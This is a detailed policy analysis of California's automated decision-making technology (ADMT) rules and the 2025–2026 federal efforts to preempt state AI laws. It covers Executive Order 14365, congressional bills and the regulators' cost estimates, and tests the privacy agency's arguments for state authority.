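On September 18, 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In the agency's September 17 letter, Kemp asked the members to reject both direct preemption and funding conditions, and to make any federal AI law a floor. He wrote that at least ten federal privacy statutes, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act, let states add protections. This oversimplified the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which preempts state law on some subjects, as his predecessor Ashkan Soltani had acknowledged. Kemp also told the subcommittee that voters had required the agency to develop ADMT rules, but omitted the useful fact that the board had adopted them in July.

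In November House leaders tried to put a moratorium into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the attempt on November 19. A draft executive order against state AI laws circulated the same day. The California Privacy Protection Agency opposed both the next day in a staff statement. "We cannot afford to press pause on privacy," Kemp said. The statement described the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July as lasting five years, but the Senate had voted to remove a ten-year moratorium. Five years was the length in a failed compromise.

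The agency was again one of many opponents. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders against the plan, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent his own letter, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption*. Congress passed the defense bill in December without a moratorium.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Section 4 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws and those that the task force should consider. The order also directed the Commerce Department to restrict broadband funding for states with laws identified in that evaluation, and the FTC to explain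 when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.

The executive order did not cancel any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress priority over state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. A president can use one to change what states must do only under a power granted by the Constitution or Congress, and Congress had declined twice that year to suspend state AI laws. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies. States seem to have reached the same conclusion. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

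The task force would have to persuade a judge. Its possible grounds include existing federal law and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The commerce argument looks weak against California's ADMT rules, which treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a commerce challenge to a California ballot measure on pork sales, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

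A free speech challenge seems more plausible. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. California's rules require a company to explain how its software reached a conclusion about someone, though they don't dictate what the conclusion should be. A federal lawyer could call the required explanation compelled speech. California could reply that the government has long required businesses to give customers factual information, and that its rules let companies withhold trade secrets.

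### Whether federal officials singled out California's rules

The order names only Colorado's AI law, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Commerce's evaluation, due on March 11, 2026, was the obvious place for California's rules to appear, but the department had neither completed nor announced it by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has published it since. The delay mattered because the funding restrictions depended on the evaluation's list of state laws, and the task force was expecting referrals from it.

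The Justice Department established the task force in a memo of January 9, 2026. There is no clear sign that the task force has challenged the ADMT rules. CalPrivacy would probably have announced such a case, but none of its ten news releases between August 28 and November 24 is about one. The last release announced that Kemp would leave in December, so a new executive director will be in charge when companies' duties begin in January.

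In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a framework for national AI legislation. The framework could not displace California's rules unless Congress enacted it.

The FTC proposed a policy statement in July, four months late. It said that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological goals. It cited Colorado's law as one that appears to force companies to do this, and argued that federal law implicitly overrides such laws where they conflict with it. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and their announcement does not mention California. Colorado has revised its law since Trump's order singled it out, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026).

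Even a final statement would not be a binding rule. The FTC was relying on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices but does not mention preempting state law. Before the proposal came out, TechFreedom, a technology think tank, argued in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that state consumer protection laws are valid unless they cannot coexist with the federal law. The retailer in the hiring example could easily obey both, because telling the applicant truthfully how its software scored her would deceive nobody.

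The FTC's theory comes closest to covering California's rules in the hiring exception, which lets an employer refuse opt-outs only if its tool does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer might adjust its tool's scores to qualify, and the FTC could argue that the exception pressured it to alter outputs. But the employer could instead leave the scores alone and offer an appeal to a human reviewer.

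### Narrower bills in 2026

In 2026, the agency focused mainly on Congress. On May 1, its board discussed federal preemption as a material risk to California's protections, according to Alston & Bird's *May Flowers Bring Fresh Insight from CalPrivacy* (2026). Kemp planned to lobby in Washington that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

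In June two House members, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California's ADMT rules would probably survive, because they apply to companies that use software to make decisions about people, not to developers that train models. The SECURE Data Act, which Obernolte also cosponsored, is a greater threat to those rules.

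Trahan has since moved further from preemption. Her FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. As revised in November 2026, it would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Kemp had asked for such a floor. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so states would still have to write most of the detailed rules. Congress had not passed it by early December.

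## The agency's arguments for state authority, tested

The agency makes the same few arguments in its letters to Congress, whether it is opposing a privacy bill or an AI moratorium. It argues that California's voters ordered the rules, that federal privacy laws usually let states go further, and that complaints about a patchwork of state laws are exaggerated. It also argues that states respond to new problems faster than Congress does, and that California's economy has thrived under strict rules. Soltani and Kemp, who signed most of the letters, rarely addressed objections to these claims.

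### The voters' mandate

Soltani and Kemp's appeal to the will of the voters has no legal force, since Congress can override a ballot measure as it can any other state law. Californians also help elect Congress. The argument is political, and its strength depends on how closely the agency's rules match what voters approved.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the drafts went much too far. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency* pointed out that Proposition 24 authorized rules on access and opt-out rights for ADMT, not on the technology in general, and that it never mentions AI. The Chamber's best example was advertising. Proposition 24 lets people opt out of ads based on tracking across different companies' sites, but the draft would also have let them opt out of ads that a company targets using only its own data about its customers.

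Board member Alastair Mactaggart raised similar objections, which were awkward for the agency because he had led the campaign for Proposition 24. In March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to advance the drafts, with Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre opposed, according to the National Law Review's *In Narrow Vote California Moves Next Generation Privacy Regs Forward* (2024). Mactaggart said the text exceeded the statute and was inconsistent with rules in Europe and Colorado. De la Torre warned that it invited lawsuits. That November the board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart again dissenting.

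Eighteen state legislators joined the critics in February 2025. In a letter, the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), they told the board that it had no authority to regulate AI and should redraft all the regulations. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reported that the Chamber had drafted the letter, which the lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed to reporters. The letter therefore shows that the legislators were willing to endorse the Chamber's position, but it adds little independent support for the legal argument.

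EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, and its allies replied that the legislators misunderstood the agency's authority. The statute partly supports them. It requires the agency to cover "profiling," which the CCPA defines broadly enough to include software that predicts a person's interests, health or performance at work. Rules on profiling can apply to AI even if the statute doesn't name it. But the clause concerns access and opt-out rights, so it offers less support for another part of the draft, which required companies to evaluate tools that identify or profile people by their physical characteristics.

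### What the agency cut in 2025

The agency released a much narrower version of its proposed regulations in May 2025. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) had covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, while the new version covered only tools that replace or substantially replace one. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency also removed opt-outs from targeted advertising and from the profiling of workers, students and people in public places, and took insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services off the list of significant decisions.

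Some of the cuts affect people like the rejected warehouse applicant. The earlier draft, unlike the final rules, would have required the retailer to send her an additional notice after the software rejected her and to evaluate its hiring tool before relying on the hiring exception.

The agency also dropped the right to opt out of ADMT training, which Soltani had cited to Congress while acknowledging that it was not yet law. CalChamber (2025) had asked the agency to remove the training restrictions, and the agency deleted the opt-out to simplify the rules for businesses "at this time." Companies must still assess the risks before using personal information to train certain tools.

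Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, worried that staff had cut the rules "to the bone," according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft*. Swati Chintala of TechEquity, a labor and housing advocacy group, told the board that an employer could escape the rules by claiming that its software did not substantially replace human decisions. In a letter on EPIC's site, a coalition complained that each draft had conceded more to business.

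The board adopted the rules 5–0 in July, according to Faegre Drinker, so Mactaggart voted for them. His vote does not settle what Proposition 24 means, but it weakens the argument that the final rules go against it. Consumer groups now have the better complaint about the mandate, because voters asked for rules on opt-out rights and the exceptions let many companies avoid offering an opt-out.

### What existing federal privacy laws allow

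The agency is right that two of the laws it cites most often, HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, set floors that states can exceed. HIPAA's rules generally override contrary state laws, but they make an exception for health privacy laws that are "more stringent." The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act preserves state laws that give people greater protection than its own financial privacy provisions.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is a mixture. It generally preserves state laws that are consistent with it, but it bars states from adding requirements on certain subjects, with exceptions for some older state laws. These subjects include:

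- the use of credit files to choose people for unsolicited offers;
- the time a credit bureau has to act on a dispute;
- the notice a company must give when it rejects someone because of a credit report;
- the contents of credit reports;
- the duties of companies that supply information to credit bureaus;
- the sharing of information among affiliated companies.

The federal rejection notice closely resembles California's right to an explanation. A lender could argue that the federal act already prevents California from adding to that notice. The CCPA avoids much of this conflict by exempting activities that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates.

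The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the last item on the list, has already overridden part of California's Financial Information Privacy Act, which the agency's letters present as an example of building on Gramm-Leach-Bliley. In cases brought by the American Bankers Association, a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 and 2008 that the federal act overrode some of the California act's limits on sharing information among affiliates, but the rest of those limits survived.

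Other federal laws preempt more broadly. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. A California ban on most unsolicited commercial email was about to take effect when the act displaced it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its own rules, although a federal appeals court held in 2023 that states may still enforce parallel requirements.

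In his September 2025 letter, Kemp named only nine of the "at least ten" federal statutes he counted as floors, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act was a poor example. The federal wiretap law and the Video Privacy Protection Act are better ones, since both leave room for stricter state laws. The June 2025 joint letter did not have this problem because it cited only HIPAA and Gramm-Leach-Bliley.

The joint letter's claim that Congress rarely preempts states without a corresponding federal law has at least one well-known exception. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax. It described the ban as temporary, renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. Similarly, Congress added most of the Fair Credit Reporting Act's bars on state rules in 1996 with an expiration date, then removed the date in 2003. These precedents weaken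 the agency's claim about tradition, but they support its concern that a temporary moratorium could last.

Supporters of preemption can also argue that most of the agency's examples cover a single industry or kind of record, and that uniformity would be more valuable in a law covering nearly every large company. But hospitals and banks also operate across state lines, and they have complied with both federal minimum standards and stricter state laws for decades. A federal minimum is therefore workable, though Congress could still choose to bar stricter state laws.

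### How different the state laws are

The California Privacy Protection Agency's June 2025 letter called state privacy laws "remarkably consistent with one another." It listed 17 other states as letting people opt out of automated processing used for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Sixteen of them do, but Utah's law has no such right. The laws are similar because most of these states copied large parts of them from one another.

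California's law is the least typical, partly because it covers employees and job applicants. According to JD Supra, only California, Colorado and New Jersey provided for rulemaking in their comprehensive privacy laws, so the detailed requirements in those states can diverge even when the statutes are alike. The agency has reduced some differences by narrowing its definition of ADMT, partly to match other jurisdictions, and by letting companies reuse a risk assessment prepared for another state if they add whatever California requires.

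The letter also cited the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, a bipartisan group formed by officials from seven states in April 2025. Its members discuss new laws and coordinate enforcement, which could spare companies from conflicting interpretations of similar rules. But the consortium cannot change the statutes, so a national employer must still check its hiring software separately against California's definition and Colorado's broader one.

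### What the cost estimates measure

In the first official estimate for the new California rules, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and reduce employment by 98,000. They worked at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy, and at California State University, Sacramento, and prepared the assessment for the agency. They estimated labor costs for about 52,000 California businesses, then used a model of the state's economy to project the wider effects. They projected that savings from reduced cybercrime would eventually outweigh the costs.

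The Chamber paid for a rebuttal, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, in which Genest and Williams (2024) reviewed the agency's assumptions for Capitol Matrix Consulting. They argued that the agency had left out companies based in other states, employee benefits, and the continuing cost of running a human process for people who opt out. They did not produce a full estimate, and some of their larger figures were speculative. For example, they took a forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy and suggested that slowing even a small part of it could cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

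Their criticism of the savings was much stronger. The agency's economists calculated the annual growth of cybercrime losses by dividing the total percentage increase by the number of years, but then compounded that rate. For corporate data breaches, this produced growth of 66% a year instead of 30%. At 66%, losses would have risen about 35-fold between 2016 and 2023, but they actually rose about sixfold. Genest and Williams calculated that correcting the growth rates cut projected business losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

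After narrowing the rules, the agency reduced its estimate of ten-year costs from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of the reduction came from a new assumption about how much cybersecurity work companies already do. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the remaining cost and the ADMT rules for 9%, or $448 million. The agency expects the ADMT rules to apply to 5,233 companies, or about $86,000 each over ten years. It based that count on its own "knowledge and expertise," without a survey.

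The agency also raised its estimate of ten-year benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the revised rules required less and took effect more slowly. The estimated benefit in the tenth year rose by 67%, almost exactly the disputed growth rate for data breaches. This suggests that the agency kept the faulty rate and moved the ten-year period one year later. All of the estimated benefits come from the audits and risk assessments. The agency put no dollar value on the benefits of the rules for automated decisions, such as an applicant's right to learn why software rejected her.

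These estimates also do not measure the cost of a patchwork, because most of the California cost would remain if Congress imposed the same duties nationally. An earlier study by Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), which the same Berkeley consultancy prepared for California's attorney general, has the same problem. It estimated the initial cost of complying with the CCPA at about $55 billion by assigning a typical cost to firms of each size, which measures the cost of complying with one privacy law rather than the added cost of complying with several different ones.

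A 2022 estimate by Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, comes closer to the question. They projected that companies would pay more than $1 trillion over ten years to comply with privacy laws outside their home states. But they assumed that all 50 states would pass such laws, and only 22 had done so by mid-2026. A better estimate would measure the extra cost of each additional state law for a company that already complies with one. The letters contain no such figure, so they do not establish that the patchwork is cheap to comply with.

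### Whether states act faster

The agency has itself been slow to make rules. Proposition 24, which voters passed in November 2020, set a deadline of July 1, 2022 for final regulations. The agency opened its first formal rulemaking a week after that deadline, and the resulting package, approved in March 2023, left out automated decisions. The board adopted the ADMT rules three years late, and companies' duties under them begin in January 2027, more than six years after voters passed the measure.

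Some of the delay was understandable. The agency was new, and it took over rulemaking from the attorney general only in 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025). It also extended one comment period because of the Los Angeles wildfires. But other states moved faster with simpler provisions. By October 2024, many had given people a right to opt out of profiling, while California still had not.

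The delay weakened one of the agency's warnings. In *CPPA Opposes Enforcement Moratorium in House Energy & Commerce Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the agency said the moratorium would remove protections that people in California and elsewhere "currently enjoy." But California's ADMT rules were still a draft in May 2025. Ten other states, including Colorado, Virginia and Texas, had opt-out rights in force, so the warning was accurate for their residents. Californians would mainly have lost a future right to opt out or demand an explanation, although the moratorium could also have affected some of their existing privacy rights.

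State legislatures provide better evidence. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Every state now has such a law, but Congress has never passed a general equivalent. In 2024 Colorado extended its privacy law to data about brain activity, and California did the same within months. Congress has passed none of the broad privacy bills proposed since 2022.

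Congress can move quickly on a narrow problem. In 2024 it took about seven weeks to pass a law against data brokers selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. It has a harder time revising a broad law once companies and advocates have organized around it. Soltani warned in April 2024 that preemption could freeze protections for 30 years. That figure was a guess, but the risk is greater if federal law sets a ceiling, because states could not fill the gaps while Congress debated.

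### California's economy

In the agency's September 2025 letter, Kemp noted that California had the world's fourth-largest economy and many of the largest AI companies. He wrote that the coexistence of state privacy laws "demonstrates" that they do not impede business or technological progress. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a state can have both a strict privacy law and a very successful technology industry, which counters predictions that such a law would ruin the industry.

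But this economic record cannot show how California would have grown without the CCPA. The state already had the world's fifth-largest economy before it passed the law in 2018. Its later rise to fourth place, ahead of Japan, partly reflected a weak yen. Companies also choose California for its universities, investors and skilled workers, and those advantages could hide economic harm from the law. The ADMT rules cannot have contributed to this record, because companies do not yet have to follow them.

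Comparing California's economy with that of a less regulated state would not show how much the CCPA costs companies. The law protects California residents, so a retailer in Texas with enough Californian customers has many of the same duties as one in San Francisco. It could therefore raise costs for companies across the country without making California's economy look worse than the other state's. A better study would compare similar companies just above and below the law's size thresholds, before and after the law took effect.

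Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Growth figures for Europe's whole economy would not have shown this change, so the study is a reason to doubt that overall growth proves privacy rules harmless. The result may not apply to California, whose law is less strict.

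The agency was more cautious when it had to assess its own rules. In its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, it checked the box for regulations that affect California's competitiveness. Its revised estimate still projected 92,000 fewer jobs in the first year, about half a percent of jobs in the state. The gains it projected for later years depended on the disputed cybercrime savings.
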